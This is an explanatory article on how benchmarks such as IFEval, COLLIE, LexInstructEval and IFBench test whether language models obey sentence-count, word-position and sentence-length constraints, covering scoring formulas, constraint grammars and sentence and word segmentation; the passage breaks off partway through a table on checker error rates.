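# Measuring whether language models obey structural constraints on output: sentence counts, word positions and sentence lengths

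## What structural constraints are and how an output is scored

A structural constraint is a requirement on the form of a text, such as how many sentences it has, which sentence a given word appears in, or how many words a particular sentence contains. Users give such constraints to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, when they ask for a summary in exactly five sentences or for a product's name in the opening line. Researchers also use them to test how precisely a model follows instructions. A short program can count sentences and words, so the test needs no human judge, and two laboratories that run the same program on the same answer get the same result.

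Counting is easy for that program and awkward for a language model, because of how the model produces text. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens so far; the software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of single steps:

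p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

No factor in this product depends on the text that comes after it. *Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model of this kind makes its choices in sequence and can hardly revisit them. Suppose a user wants a sentence of twelve words. After the ninth word only three remain, and if the clause already under way needs five, the sentence will miss the target. Diffusion language models start from masked or noisy text and refine all of it over several passes, so they can replace an early token that no longer fits (*Can You Detect the Difference?*, 2025). A reasoning model can draft the sentence and count its words in the intermediate working it writes before its final answer, though it still usually generates that answer token by token.

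*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) shows that next-token probabilities offer no tractable general method for sampling exactly from the texts that satisfy a condition on the whole text. Even for a fixed length, the sum that normalizes their probabilities is #P-hard to compute, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. This result applies to exact sampling and doesn't rule out a model obeying such a condition. A user who wants five sentences needs only one acceptable text, which a model can produce by keeping count as it writes.

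### Three constraints and their notation

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Rule-Execution Tracking Machine For Transformer-Based Text Generation*, opened with a request that few systems of the time could handle. The second sentence of the text had to be 15 words long and mention "apple", and the sixth had to mention "orange", in the singular or the plural. They translated it into predicates, which are functions that return true or false. With Len for the length predicate, the request reads:

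InSen(apple, 2) ∧ Len(2, 15) ∧ (InSen(orange, 6) ∨ InSen(oranges, 6))

∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". InSen(w, k) is a word position constraint, true if the word w occurs in the k-th sentence. A stricter version requires w to be the m-th word of that sentence. Len(k, l) is a sentence length constraint, true if the k-th sentence has l words. SentCount(l) is true if the whole text has exactly l sentences. *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Chen and Wan, 2023) uses this constraint in prompts such as "Generate a paragraph with exactly 5 sentences." The apple request contains no SentCount, but it implies a minimum of six sentences, because "orange" must appear in the sixth.

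To help models obey constraints, Wang and colleagues run a tracking program alongside the model. At every step, the program updates the model on which predicates already hold and how many tokens remain. In one of their examples, the output must contain "car" and "snow" and be nine tokens long, and the model writes "The woman cannot drive her car in the snow". After "car", the tracker shows that three tokens remain and "snow" is still missing, and "in the snow" meets both requirements. These updates sharply raised compliance with constraints that fixed sentence length. An ordinary chat model doesn't get them, so it has to keep track of this information itself.

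### Neighbouring kinds of requirement

A lexical constraint requires only that certain words appear or do not appear. "Mention apples" is lexical because the word can go in any sentence. InSen(apple, 2) also requires the word to be in the second sentence, so a text that mentions apples only in its first sentence meets the lexical part of the constraint but fails the structural part.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Open Text Generation*, separated stylistic constraints, such as a flowery manner or a humorous tone, from structural ones, which cover length, spacing and formatting but not content. To score style, they paid crowd workers to rate each output on a five-point scale. The workers agreed only loosely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement at chance level). To score numbers of words,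 sentences and paragraphs, the researchers used a program to count them. They also classed words like "short" and "concise" as structural constraints. A program can count the words in an email that was meant to be concise, but the request sets no target to compare the count with.

Data formats such as JSON, which programs use to exchange data, also constrain form in a way that a program can check. But a parser only accepts or rejects the text, whereas a sentence or word count can miss the requested number by a little or a lot. Much of the scoring described below uses the size of that error.

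### Scoring a single output

A checker is the program that decides whether an output meets a constraint. Given the text "The cat slept. Rain fell on the old tin roof. Nobody woke.", it first splits the text into sentences and words, a step called segmentation. People and software rarely disagree about where sentences end in text this simple, but they do in messier writing. The checker should also ignore capitalization, so that a search for "rain" finds "Rain".

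| Constraint | What the checker finds | A target the text meets | A target the text misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentCount(l) | 3 sentences | SentCount(3) | SentCount(4): one sentence too few |
| InSen(w, k) | "rain" in sentence 2 | InSen(rain, 2) | InSen(rain, 3): one sentence too early |
| w as m-th word of sentence k | "old" is word 5 of sentence 2 | "old" as word 5 | "tin" as word 5: it is word 6 |
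| Len(k, l) | sentence 2 has 7 words | Len(2, 7) | Len(2, 8): one word too few |

All the failures in the last column are near misses, but pass-or-fail scoring treats them the same as a forty-sentence text that fails SentCount(4). Whether that is fair depends on how the text will be used. A form field that holds 50 words cuts off the fifty-first, while a reader who asked for about a page will not notice an extra word. Lu and colleagues described the outputs of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, as "accurate but not precise" in structure, meaning often close to the requested number but seldom equal to it. An evaluator needs more than one measure to capture this pattern.

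### From verdicts to scores

For each prompt i of the n that a model answers, tᵢ is the target, cᵢ is the count the checker finds, and eᵢ is the absolute difference between them. The table applies the usual measures to five invented outputs. The targets are 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 sentences, and the model writes 5, 11, 14, 21 and 26.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | share of outputs with eᵢ = 0 | 20% |
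| Accuracy within a tolerance d | share of outputs with eᵢ ≤ d | 100% for d = 1 |
| Mean absolute error | (1/n) Σ eᵢ | 0.8 sentences |
| Pearson correlation | Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(cᵢ − c̄) / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² × Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²) | 0.995 |

In the last formula, t̄ and c̄ are the averages of the targets and of the counts. Four of the five outputs fail even though the correlation is 0.995. Correlation measures whether the counts rise in step with the targets, not whether they equal the targets. A model that always wrote one sentence too many, or twice the number requested, would have a correlation of exactly 1 and never comply.

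Chen and Wan found a similar pattern when they asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, for single sentences of 5 to 30 words. The requested and actual lengths correlated at 0.994 and the average error was 0.6 words, but only 50.8% of the sentences had exactly the requested length. Exact-match rate and average error can also rank two models in opposite order. In the same study, the larger of two Llama 2 chat models from Meta produced the exact number of sentences more often than the smaller one (29.6% against 23.9%), but it evidently missed by more when it was wrong, since its average error was larger (4.95 sentences against 2.93).

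A tolerance can make a word-position constraint too easy to meet. Chen and Wan counted InSen(w, k) as met within ±n if w appeared anywhere from sentence k − n to sentence k + n. With n = 3 and k = 4, w can appear in any of the first seven sentences, so almost any placement passes in a short paragraph.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gives partial credit in another way. Each checker returns a pass-or-fail verdict and a score between 0 and 1, so a 48-word output with a target of 50 words scores about 0.96 but still fails. Subtracting the pass rate from the average score shows how much of a model's failure is partial compliance. Vasileva reads a large gap as a sign that the model understood the constraint but failed to follow it. This is plausible for counts, but the gap alone cannot show what the model understood.

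Prompts often have several constraints, and there are then two ways to average the scores. Suppose each of m prompts has k constraints, and let sᵢⱼ be 1 if output i meets its j-th constraint and 0 otherwise.

per-constraint rate = (1/mk) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

all-pass rate = (1/m) Σᵢ (sᵢ₁ × sᵢ₂ × … × sᵢₖ)

The product in the second formula is 1 only if every factor is 1. If the prompt asked for SentCount(3), InSen(rain, 2) and Len(2, 8), the cat story would score two thirds on the first measure and zero on the second. The gap between the rates depends on how the failures are distributed across prompts. For example, if two models each answer four prompts with four constraints per prompt, and one misses a single constraint in every prompt while the other misses all four in one prompt and none elsewhere, both have a per-constraint rate of 75%. But the first model's all-pass rate is 0% and the second's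 is 75%. Only the all-pass rate measures how often a text meets all its requirements, so it is the more useful rate for someone who needs them all met.

### IFEval and the strict and loose scores

Program-checked constraints became a standard test with IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google and Yale introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). They argued that human evaluation is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and that a language model acting as judge makes its own errors. They therefore used only what they called verifiable instructions. They listed 25 types, such as keywords to include or avoid, numbers of words and paragraphs, JSON output, all-lowercase text and a ban on commas, and wrote 541 prompts, each with one to three instructions.

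The team appended one to three random constraints to a base task, then used a language model with a few worked examples to find and discard contradictory combinations, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. They used the same technique to reword the remaining prompts, because a good score on a single phrasing of each constraint might reflect familiarity with that phrasing. Finally, they checked and edited each prompt by hand.

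A checker that compares strings literally makes mistakes of its own. If the prompt demands the closing line "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model sets part of that line in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold type break the match. Zhou and colleagues therefore report two scores. Strict accuracy applies the checker to the output as it stands. Loose accuracy applies it to eight versions of the output and accepts the output if any one of them passes:

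loose(output) = 1 if strict(versionₜ(output)) = 1 for at least one t from 1 to 8

The versions come from three edits: removing the asterisks of markdown formatting, removing the first line (often "Sure, here it is:") and removing the last line (often "Hope it helps."). Each edit can be on or off, which makes eight combinations. Because one of these is the unedited original, loose accuracy can never fall below strict accuracy. It can be too lenient, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge for word counts. If the cat story has "Here is your story." on a line above it, the text fails SentCount(3) under the strict rule but correctly passes under the loose one. However, a four-sentence story also passes under the loose rule if its first sentence is on its own line.

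Each model gets four scores, because the all-pass and per-constraint rates are each computed under the strict and loose rules. In 2023 GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts under the strict rule and 79.3% under the loose one. Its per-constraint rates were 83.6% and 85.4%. Opening lines and bold type thus accounted for only about two percentage points, and in most failures the model had actually broken a constraint.

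Other evaluators have reused the design. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) keeps 16 of the 25 types, attaches them to tasks about recent newspaper articles, and averages the two rates into one score, so an answer that meets two of three constraints scores one third. Inspect Evals, a British government library of model tests, includes a packaged version of *IFEval*. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, uses the strict and loose settings and both rates. It also gives zero to any answer that is incoherent or in the wrong language, whatever constraints the answer meets. Without this kind of rule, "Banana. Banana. Banana." would get a perfect score on SentCount(3). Leading models have since come close to the maximum score on IFEval, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses it alongside IFBench, a harder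 set with 58 constraint types.

IFEval is a rather weak test of the three constraints defined above, even apart from its age. None of its 25 types fixes the length of a particular sentence, and the nearest thing to a word position constraint sets the first word of a given paragraph. Its sentence counts are given only as "at least", "around" or "at most" a number. One prompt, in a copy of the set on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, is a question about which green-eyed monster makes people jealous, to be answered in fewer than three sentences. A model can meet that limit by answering briefly, as it might have done anyway. A bound allows many counts instead of one, so a model can leave itself a wide margin. The five invented outputs above score 20% accuracy if 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 are treated as exact targets, but 80% if they are treated as minimums.

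## How benchmarks state constraints and build test items

Zhou and colleagues edited IFEval's prompts by hand, but a benchmark with thousands of items and exact targets needs a notation from which one program can write the instruction in English and another can check the answer. The predicates InSen, Len and SentCount form such a notation, but each new kind of constraint would need its own predicate. A formal grammar avoids this by using a short list of replacement rules, from which a program can build any number of constraints with the same few parts.

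### The COLLIE grammar

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COLLIE*, started from two observations. Constraints apply at different levels of text, from single characters up to whole passages, and most of them fix either how many units a text has at some level or what stands at a particular place. Their grammar has a rule for each part of a constraint:

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S → (level(ξ) = ℓ) ∧ M | A full specification S sets the level ℓ of the generated text ξ and adds a multi-constraint M |
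| M → C, or C ∧ M, or C ∨ M | M is one base constraint C, or several joined by "and" or "or" |
| C → count(…) ⊕ n, or pos(…) ∘ v | A base constraint compares a count with a number n, or the unit at some position with a string v |
| T → ξ, or pos(T, ℓ, n) | The text T under inspection is the whole output or a part of it |
| ℓ → char, word, sentence, paragraph or passage | These are the levels |

The sign ⊕ stands for any of =, ≠, >, <, ≤ and ≥, while ∘ can only be = or ≠.

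If the last argument of the count constraint is a string, it counts occurrences of that string, so count(ξ, word, "happy") ≤ 3 allows "happy" at most three times, and count(ξ, word, "happy") > 0 requires it to appear. If the last argument is a level, the constraint applies to every unit at that level, so count(ξ, char, sentence) = 50 requires each sentence to have 50 characters. The pos constraint applies to the unit at a given position, so pos(ξ, word, 3) = "happy" requires the third word to be "happy". Negative positions count from the end.

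The rule for T is recursive, so a constraint can narrow the text in stages. A program evaluates pos(pos(ξ, paragraph, 3), sentence, −1) from the inside out, finding the third paragraph and then taking its last sentence. In the apple request from Wang and colleagues, InSen(apple, 2) becomes count(pos(ξ, sentence, 2), word, "apple") > 0, and Len(2, 15) becomes count(pos(ξ, sentence, 2), word, sentence) = 15.

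Yao and colleagues call a constraint with its targets left blank a constraint structure. Their dataset uses 13 structures, eight of which concern sentence counts, word positions or sentence lengths:

| Required output, with example targets | Sentence count | Word position | Sentence length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence of 82 characters, including spaces | – | – | exact |
| A sentence of 10 words, with "soft", "beach" and "math" as words 3, 7 and 10 | – | any place | exact |
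| A sentence of at least 20 words, all of them short | – | – | minimum |
| A paragraph whose sentences all begin with "soft" | – | first word | – |
| A paragraph of at least 4 sentences without "the", "and" or "of" | minimum | – | – |
| A paragraph of exactly 4 sentences, each with 10 to 15 words | exact | – | range |
| A paragraph of at least 3 sentences, each with at least 15 words | minimum | – | minimum |
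| A paragraph of 2 sentences that end in "math" and "rock" | exact | last word | – |

Of the remaining five, three concern the letters of a single word, one requires certain words anywhere in a sentence, and one specifies the last sentence of each paragraph.

The grammar can express far more than these structures use. Each length target applies either to a one-sentence output or to every sentence in the output, so no item sets a length for one particular sentence in a longer text, such as 15 words for the second sentence. None of the structures contains an "or".

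An example shows how a structure becomes a test item. A researcher writes a structure for a sentence with a maximum length and a given third-to-last word:

count(ξ, word, sentence) ≤ ∗ ∧ pos(ξ, word, −3) = ∗

A program then searches a collection of texts for a sentence that can supply the targets and finds "The only thing that will redeem mankind is cooperation." The program sets the word limit to 10 and the required word to "mankind". Another program uses a template to translate each base constraint into English and joins the pieces into a prompt. GPT-3.5 answered with 13 words and put "mankind" last, so the checker rejected the sentence on both counts. Only the first step, writing the structure, takes human work. A code sample in the 2024 conference version of *COLLIE* passes the text and the target to the checker as separate inputs, so one checker can test every item built from the same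 structure.

Translating a formula into English can introduce errors. In the published list of structures, one sample instruction asks for words of "less than six characters", but the formula beside it accepts six. A sentence containing "garden" would break the instruction and still pass. A benchmark that scores outputs against the formula measures obedience to the instruction only where the two agree.

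### The LexInstructEval triplet

*LexInstructEval* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) writes each constraint as a triplet (Procedure, Relation, Value). The procedure locates the relevant part of the text, the relation is a comparison such as "equals" or "contains", and the value is the target. The paper calls all its constraints lexical, but those that count sentences or fix a word's position are structural in the sense used here.

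A procedure is a path of one or more steps, each pairing a level with a predicate. There are ten levels: the whole answer, paragraph, line, bullet point, sentence, word, Chinese character, letter, punctuation mark, and any pattern that a regular expression can describe. The predicates select or count:

| Predicate | Effect |
|---|---|
| @N | selects the N-th element; @-1 selects the last, and @ alone selects all |
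| !N | selects everything before the N-th element |
| $N | selects everything after the N-th element |
| % | selects what stands between the elements, such as a divider between paragraphs |
| # | counts the elements |

The instruction "three sentences, the second of 12 words, its last word 'rain'" is a single formula in COLLIE's notation. The formula begins with level(ξ) = paragraph and joins the conditions with ∧. In LexInstructEval, the same instruction is a set of triplets, shown here with an arrow between the steps of a path.

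| Requirement | COLLIE | LexInstructEval |
|---|---|---|
| Three sentences | count(ξ, sentence, paragraph) = 3 | (sentence #, =, 3) |
| 12 words in the second | count(pos(ξ, sentence, 2), word, sentence) = 12 | (sentence @2 → word #, =, 12) |
| "rain" as its last word | pos(pos(ξ, sentence, 2), word, −1) = "rain" | (sentence @2 → word @-1, equal, "rain") |

Both versions settle something the English leaves slightly open, namely whether "its" refers to the second sentence or to the whole text.

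LexInstructEval's checker handles each triplet in three stages. Suppose a model writes, "The cat slept. All night the old tin roof rattled and drummed under the rain. Nobody woke." For the triplet about length, the checker follows the path, splitting the full answer into sentences and keeping the second (element isolation). The path ends in #, so the checker replaces the sentence with its number of words, 12 (target identification). It then compares 12 with the value and returns true (adjudication). For the triplet about "rain", the path ends in a selection instead of a count, so the checker keeps the word itself and compares strings. If the model had written "in rain" instead of "under the rain", the sentence would have 11 words, so it would fail the length triplet but still pass the one about "rain".

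When a path selects several elements, every one of them must satisfy the constraint. An answer fails (sentence @ → word #, ≥, 10) if even one of its sentences has nine words. COLLIE applies the same rule when it counts over a level.

LexInstructEval's notation can refer to everything before or after a point in the text, which COLLIE's notation has no way to express. COLLIE can join alternatives with "or", as in the request for "orange" or "oranges". The LexInstructEval paper describes no such connective, though a regular expression could cover that case.

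### Impossible and unnatural targets

Either notation can express a request that no text can meet. Yao and colleagues give the example of a two-word sentence beginning with "The", which has no grammatical answer. Such an item lowers every model's score without measuring ability. They distinguish it from requests that are possible but implausible, such as a sentence of 1,928 words. The example targets in the table above are also implausible. "The long soft sand of the beach ruined our math" has 10 words and puts "soft", "beach" and "math" in the right places, but hardly anyone would write it unprompted. Implausible items are a fair test of control over form but a poor guide to how a model handles the requests users make.

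Yao and colleagues deal with both problems by taking the targets from existing text in English Wikipedia, a collection of news articles, and Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. They draw 300 random documents from each source, take up to 100 sentences, paragraphs or passages from each document, and keep up to 100 sets of targets per structure and source. All the targets in an item come from the same piece of text, so they can be met together. If a sentence has ten words, for example, the targets are its length and its third, seventh and tenth words, and the original sentence satisfies them all. For forbidden words, the program checks a short list ("the", "and", "of") and keeps the words that don't appear in the text.

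This method yields few different targets for sentence counts, because paragraphs in the sources tend to have similar numbers of sentences. The program must also remove captions, web addresses and copyright lines, which it identifies by rules of thumb. The team checked only five of each hundred sets of targets by eye, with extra manual filtering for three structures. Targets taken from real text can also make unnatural requests. One item requires a passage whose four paragraphs end in four given sentences about a property company, including "An investment in GPT yields 6.6 percent" (GPT is the company's initials). It seems unlikely that a user would request those sentences in those positions. Google's interface to its PaLM 2 model blocked the prompt.

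Ren and colleagues have no source text to serve as proof, so they first filter the triplets by rule. Numerical relations may follow only a count, which excludes nonsense such as asking whether a sentence's text is greater than 5. "Starts with" and "ends with" may follow only @, because a rule about how the text before sentence 5 begins would duplicate a simpler rule about sentence 1. Templates turn the surviving triplets into English or Chinese. Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, then screens them for awkward wording and obvious contradictions, and expert annotators read what remains.

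The filtering rules Ren and colleagues describe all apply to one triplet at a time. They would accept both (sentence #, =, 3) and (sentence @5, contain, "rain") because each is well formed, even though a three-sentence text has no fifth sentence. Reviewers have to catch such conflicts. This one is easy to spot, but contradictions that depend on arithmetic across several constraints are easier to miss.

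Vasileva automates that arithmetic in her benchmark, the Constraint Saturation Evaluation. For a prompt with k constraints, a program draws k of 36 types at random, fills in their targets, shuffles their order and runs a compatibility check. If the check finds a conflict, the program discards the set and draws again. Some pairs can never go together, such as sentences that grow steadily longer and sentences that alternate between short and long. Others conflict only for certain targets. A text of exactly 50 words cannot have six sentences of at least ten words each, because those need 60. In general, with W words in total, s sentences and a minimum of w words per sentence, the check requires

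s × w ≤ W

Other constraints can also imply a sentence count. One type requires the last words of successive sentences to begin with letters that spell a word such as STORM, which means exactly five sentences. The check also rejects combining this with a requirement for three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, which needs at least six.

Rejections become common as sets grow. Vasileva estimated the rates below from 200,000 random draws for each set size k. The last column comes from a simple model in which every pair of constraints has an independent 6.2% chance of conflicting, a figure chosen to match the rate at k = 4. A set of k constraints contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the model predicts a rejection rate of 1 − 0.938^(k(k − 1)/2).

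| Constraints per prompt (k) | Pairs in the set | Rejected, by Vasileva's estimate | Rejected, by the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 32% | 32% |
| 6 | 15 | 61% | 62% |
| 8 | 28 | 82% | 83% |
| 10 | 45 | 94% | 94% |
| 12 | 66 | 98% | 99% |

The close fit suggests that the growing number of pairs accounts for almost all of the rise. Even at twelve constraints, the 2% of combinations that remain number about 24 million, which is enough material.

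However, those combinations are not a fair sample of the 36 types. If a type conflicts with only one other, a random set of four that includes it has a 91% chance of being kept, ignoring conflicts among the rest of the set. If it conflicts with seven, the chance is 50%. In sets of twelve, the chances fall to 69% and 5%, so the type with seven conflicts goes from somewhat under-represented to nearly absent. Exact sentence counts are prone to this effect because many other constraints also determine or limit the number of sentences. Rejection also narrows the range of targets. For example, a sentence count combined with the STORM constraint is kept only if it is five.

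To reduce this bias, Vasileva excluded candidate constraints that would have clashed with too many others. One required sentence lengths to follow the Fibonacci sequence from 3 and 4 words, which would have fixed the number, length and order of the sentences, so she replaced it with a looser rule that each sentence must be longer than the previous two combined. She also compared how hard the constraints in each group of prompts were on their own and found no significant difference between small and large sets (p = 0.96), so models are unlikely to fail on large sets merely because those sets contain harder constraints. The comparison does not show that the mix of constraint types stayed the same, because average difficulty could hold steady even if most sentence-count constraints dropped out of the large sets.

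To remove unnatural constraints, she tried each candidate alone on three models and dropped those that almost always passed or almost always failed. She dropped the constraint that words alternate strictly between short and long after three attempts to set the lengths produced no passing answer. Ordinary English text has too many short words for that pattern. The filter is practical, but it makes the choice of constraints depend partly on what those three models could do.

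Checking a set of constraints for known conflicts also gives weaker assurance that the set can be satisfied than having a real sentence that satisfies it, because a set can pass the check and still have no solution. One of the 36 types requires the phrase "This text contains exactly N words", with N in digits, and another forbids digits. No text can satisfy both, yet the published list of conflicts omits the pair. The list may be out of date compared with the program that checks for conflicts, since it also describes a JSON constraint where the final set of types has a table constraint. If the program misses the pair too, every model fails every prompt that contains it, and larger sets are more likely to contain it.

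Vasileva also included 444 prompts that she knew to be impossible, such as one that bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". None of the 15 models passed any of these prompts in full, which is evidence that the checkers do not wrongly pass answers to contradictory prompts. However, this test cannot identify impossible prompts among those she meant to be solvable.

### Generated items and hand-written templates

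IFBench, the harder successor to IFEval, relies much more on human judgement. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote its constraint templates by hand, partly from suggestions by language model users, and kept only those that a short Python function could check. A program fills each template's blanks from a fixed range of values. The team added most of the filled templates to real user prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They used only prompts that had never been public, which lowers the risk that a model was trained on the test. Annotators checked that each constraint suited its prompt, since a rule about code makes no sense in a request for a summary.

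| Benchmark | Kinds of constraint | Test items | What the model must write about |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLLIE | 13 structures | 2,080, with 1,435 distinct prompts | anything that fits the form |
| LexInstructEval | paths over 10 levels | 2,475: 1,243 in English and 1,232 in Chinese | tasks inspired by an existing instruction dataset |
| Constraint Saturation Evaluation | 36 types | 4,527 | a given topic |
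| IFBench | 58 templates | 300 | mostly a real user's request |

IFBench's real prompts make it closer to ordinary use. A model answering a COLLIE prompt can choose any subject that makes the constraint easy to meet, whereas in IFBench it must also answer a user's question, and the two demands can conflict. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must begin with the next letter of the alphabet. The best summary would almost certainly break that constraint. They inspected the items to remove cases where a model could not satisfy both the question and the constraint. They also built a version in which the constraint arrives later in the conversation, as a request to rewrite an earlier answer.

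Several of the templates concern sentences. One requires a keyword in the N-th sentence, and a stricter one requires it to be the m-th word of that sentence. COLLIE's paragraph structures never test this full word position constraint. Another template requires each sentence to be a fixed number of words longer than the one before. Exact sentence counts appear only within more complex requests, such as a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters of the alphabet in order. No template sets the length of a single chosen sentence.

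Hand-writing also limits how precisely IFBench can measure performance on any single constraint. With 300 prompts and at most two constraints in each, a template appears five to ten times on average, so one extra success can move its pass rate by 10 to 20 percentage points. The total IFBench score is much steadier. COLLIE, by comparison, averages 160 items per structure.

Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 templates for training models and describe them as separate from the test. But the template that places a keyword as the m-th word of the n-th sentence appears in both lists in nearly identical words. For a model trained on the training templates, this part of IFBench tests a familiar constraint on new prompts.

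## Deciding where sentences and words begin and end

Whether a text satisfies the formula count(ξ, sentence, paragraph) = 3 depends on the routine that splits the text into sentences, which the formula doesn't specify. Benchmarks use different routines, so the same answer can meet a target in one benchmark and miss it in another.

### Counting words

The simplest rule for English is to split at white space. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for WISE, a suite of tests that mostly ask for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Anything between two spaces counts as one word, including "don't", "well-known" and "$3.50". A free-standing dash and the hash sign that marks a markdown heading also count as words.

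IFEval's code instead uses the regular expression `\w+`, which finds unbroken runs of letters, digits and underscores. An apostrophe, hyphen or decimal point ends the run, so "don't" becomes "don" and "t". This is deliberate, at least for hyphens. Google Research's *instructions_util_test.py* (2024), a file of tests for the code, includes the sentence "Hyphenated-word has two word counts." and expects a count of six.

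A single apostrophe can change whether an answer meets an exact word count. In an example that Zhan and colleagues print, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was asked for exactly five words and wrote "Gold's chemical symbol is Au." The answer passes in WISE, but IFEval's rule would split "Gold's" in two and count six words. This seldom matters in IFEval because its word counts are bounds, such as "more than 400 words", an example given by Zhou and colleagues. Splitting on white space is probably closer to what users mean, since word processors generally count a hyphenated compound as one word.

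Neither rule works for Chinese, which has no spaces between words. For 猫睡着了。雨下了一夜。 ("The cat fell asleep. It rained all night."), splitting at white space gives one word, and \w+ gives two, because only the full stops interrupt the run of characters. *LexInstructEval* splits English words at white space in most cases, but for Chinese it has a separate level that counts single characters, of which this text has nine.

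### Finding the ends of sentences

A full stop can end a sentence, but it can also mark an abbreviation or a decimal. Many evaluators use NLTK, a Python library for processing language, to decide where sentences end. Yao and colleagues used its sentence tokenizer to split the source texts from which COLLIE takes its targets. Their guarantee that each target is met by at least one real text therefore holds only if the scoring program splits sentences the same way.

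NLTK's currently recommended tokenizer, Punkt, comes already trained for English. In the example supplied with the code, it correctly ignores the full stops in "Mr. Smith" and "Johann S. Bach". In a blog post, Davis (2012) tried Punkt on messier text, and it had trouble with "e.g.", "i.e." and numbered lists. It also split quoted sentences off from the longer sentences around them, leaving a stray quotation mark.

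IFEval's code uses Punkt to count sentences but also contains a second, hand-written splitter. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reuses both in MathIF, a benchmark that adds constraints to mathematics problems. The hand-written splitter first turns line breaks into spaces. It then protects full stops in a list of patterns, such as titles ("Dr."), web endings (".com"), decimals and single letters. Next it moves closing quotation marks in front of the punctuation they follow. Every unprotected full stop, question mark or exclamation mark then ends a sentence.

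The table applies these rules to some hard cases. The last column gives the number of sentences that most readers would probably count.

| Text | Words, split at white space | Words, by \w+ | Sentences, by the hand-written splitter | Sentences, by a reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Smith paid $3.50. | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| It's a well-known roof. | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| The cat slept; rain fell. | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
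| "Where are you?" she asked. | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| She chose plan B. Then it rained. | 7 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 1. Feed the cat. 2. Fix the roof. | 8 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Three lines: "- Feed the cat", "- Fix the roof", "- Sleep" | 10 | 7 | 1 | 3, or none |
| A heading, "# The storm", above the line "Rain fell." | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 猫睡着了。雨下了一夜。 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The splitter both adds false sentence breaks and misses real ones. It separates a question from the "she asked" that follows, and it treats the "B." in "plan B." as an initial, which joins two sentences. Even people disagree about whether a bullet point without a full stop is a sentence.

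A sentence count can be correct even when a boundary is wrong. If a splitter joins the heading "# The storm" to the text "Rain fell.", it counts one sentence, as a reader would, but that sentence is "# The storm Rain fell." A model asked for a first sentence of two words would then fail the check even though it followed the instruction. Word position constraints are especially sensitive to such errors. A false break near the start of a text adds only one to the sentence count, but it renumbers every later sentence, so a word correctly placed in the fifth sentence appears to be in the sixth.

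Google Research's tests show little about how well the Punkt counter works on ordinary prose. Google Research runs it on four strings of meaningless letters, such as "xx,x! xxxx. x(x)x?", in which every punctuation mark that could end a sentence does. The sentences with "U.S.A", "Ph.D." and ".com" test only the hand-written splitter. Fu and colleagues disabled the sentence-count check in their version of the code. The numbered steps and formulas in mathematical answers would cause many errors with either splitter.

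### One text and two checkers

Suppose a model writes "Dr. Lee's well-fed cat slept. Rain fell." Checker A ends a sentence at every full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space or the end of the text, and splits words at white space. Checker B finds sentences with IFEval's hand-written splitter and words with the regular expression `\w+`.

| Requirement | Reader | Checker A | Checker B |
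|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences | 2: pass | 3: fail | 2: pass |
| Seven words in total | 7: pass | 7: pass | 9: fail |
| "cat" in the first sentence | pass | in the second: fail | pass |
| Five words in the first sentence | 5: pass | 1: fail | 7: fail |

Suppose a prompt asks for two sentences and seven words, and the answer includes "Dr.", "Lee's" and "well-fed". A reader would find nothing wrong with the answer, but two checkers both reject it. Checker A counts "Dr." as a complete sentence. Checker B counts the sentences correctly but counts "Lee's" and "well-fed" as two words each.

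Evaluators can reduce ambiguity about what to count by stating the counting rule in the prompt, as COLLIE does when it tells the model to include white space in a character count. They can also run two checkers on the same outputs and read the ones on which the checkers disagree.

### How often a checker is wrong

*LexInstructEval* compared its checker's verdicts with those of human experts on 500 instances and found 97% agreement, which leaves about 15 disagreements. With a sample of this size, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 5%. Some of the disagreements may be the experts' mistakes, since people miscount too. But the disagreement rate for sentence counts and positions may well be higher, because the 97% figure covers every kind of constraint in the benchmark, including easy ones such as a forbidden word.

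An error rate of 3% hardly matters for a model that fails half the time, but it matters a good deal for one that almost never fails. Let a be the share of outputs that truly comply, r the share of compliant outputs that the checker wrongly rejects, and q the share of non-compliant outputs that it wrongly accepts. The measured pass rate is then

m = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)q

The 97% figure doesn't show how many of the errors are wrong rejections and how many are wrong acceptances. The results below assume that r and q are both 3%.

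| True compliance | Measured pass rate | Share of recorded failures that are checker errors |
|---|---|---|
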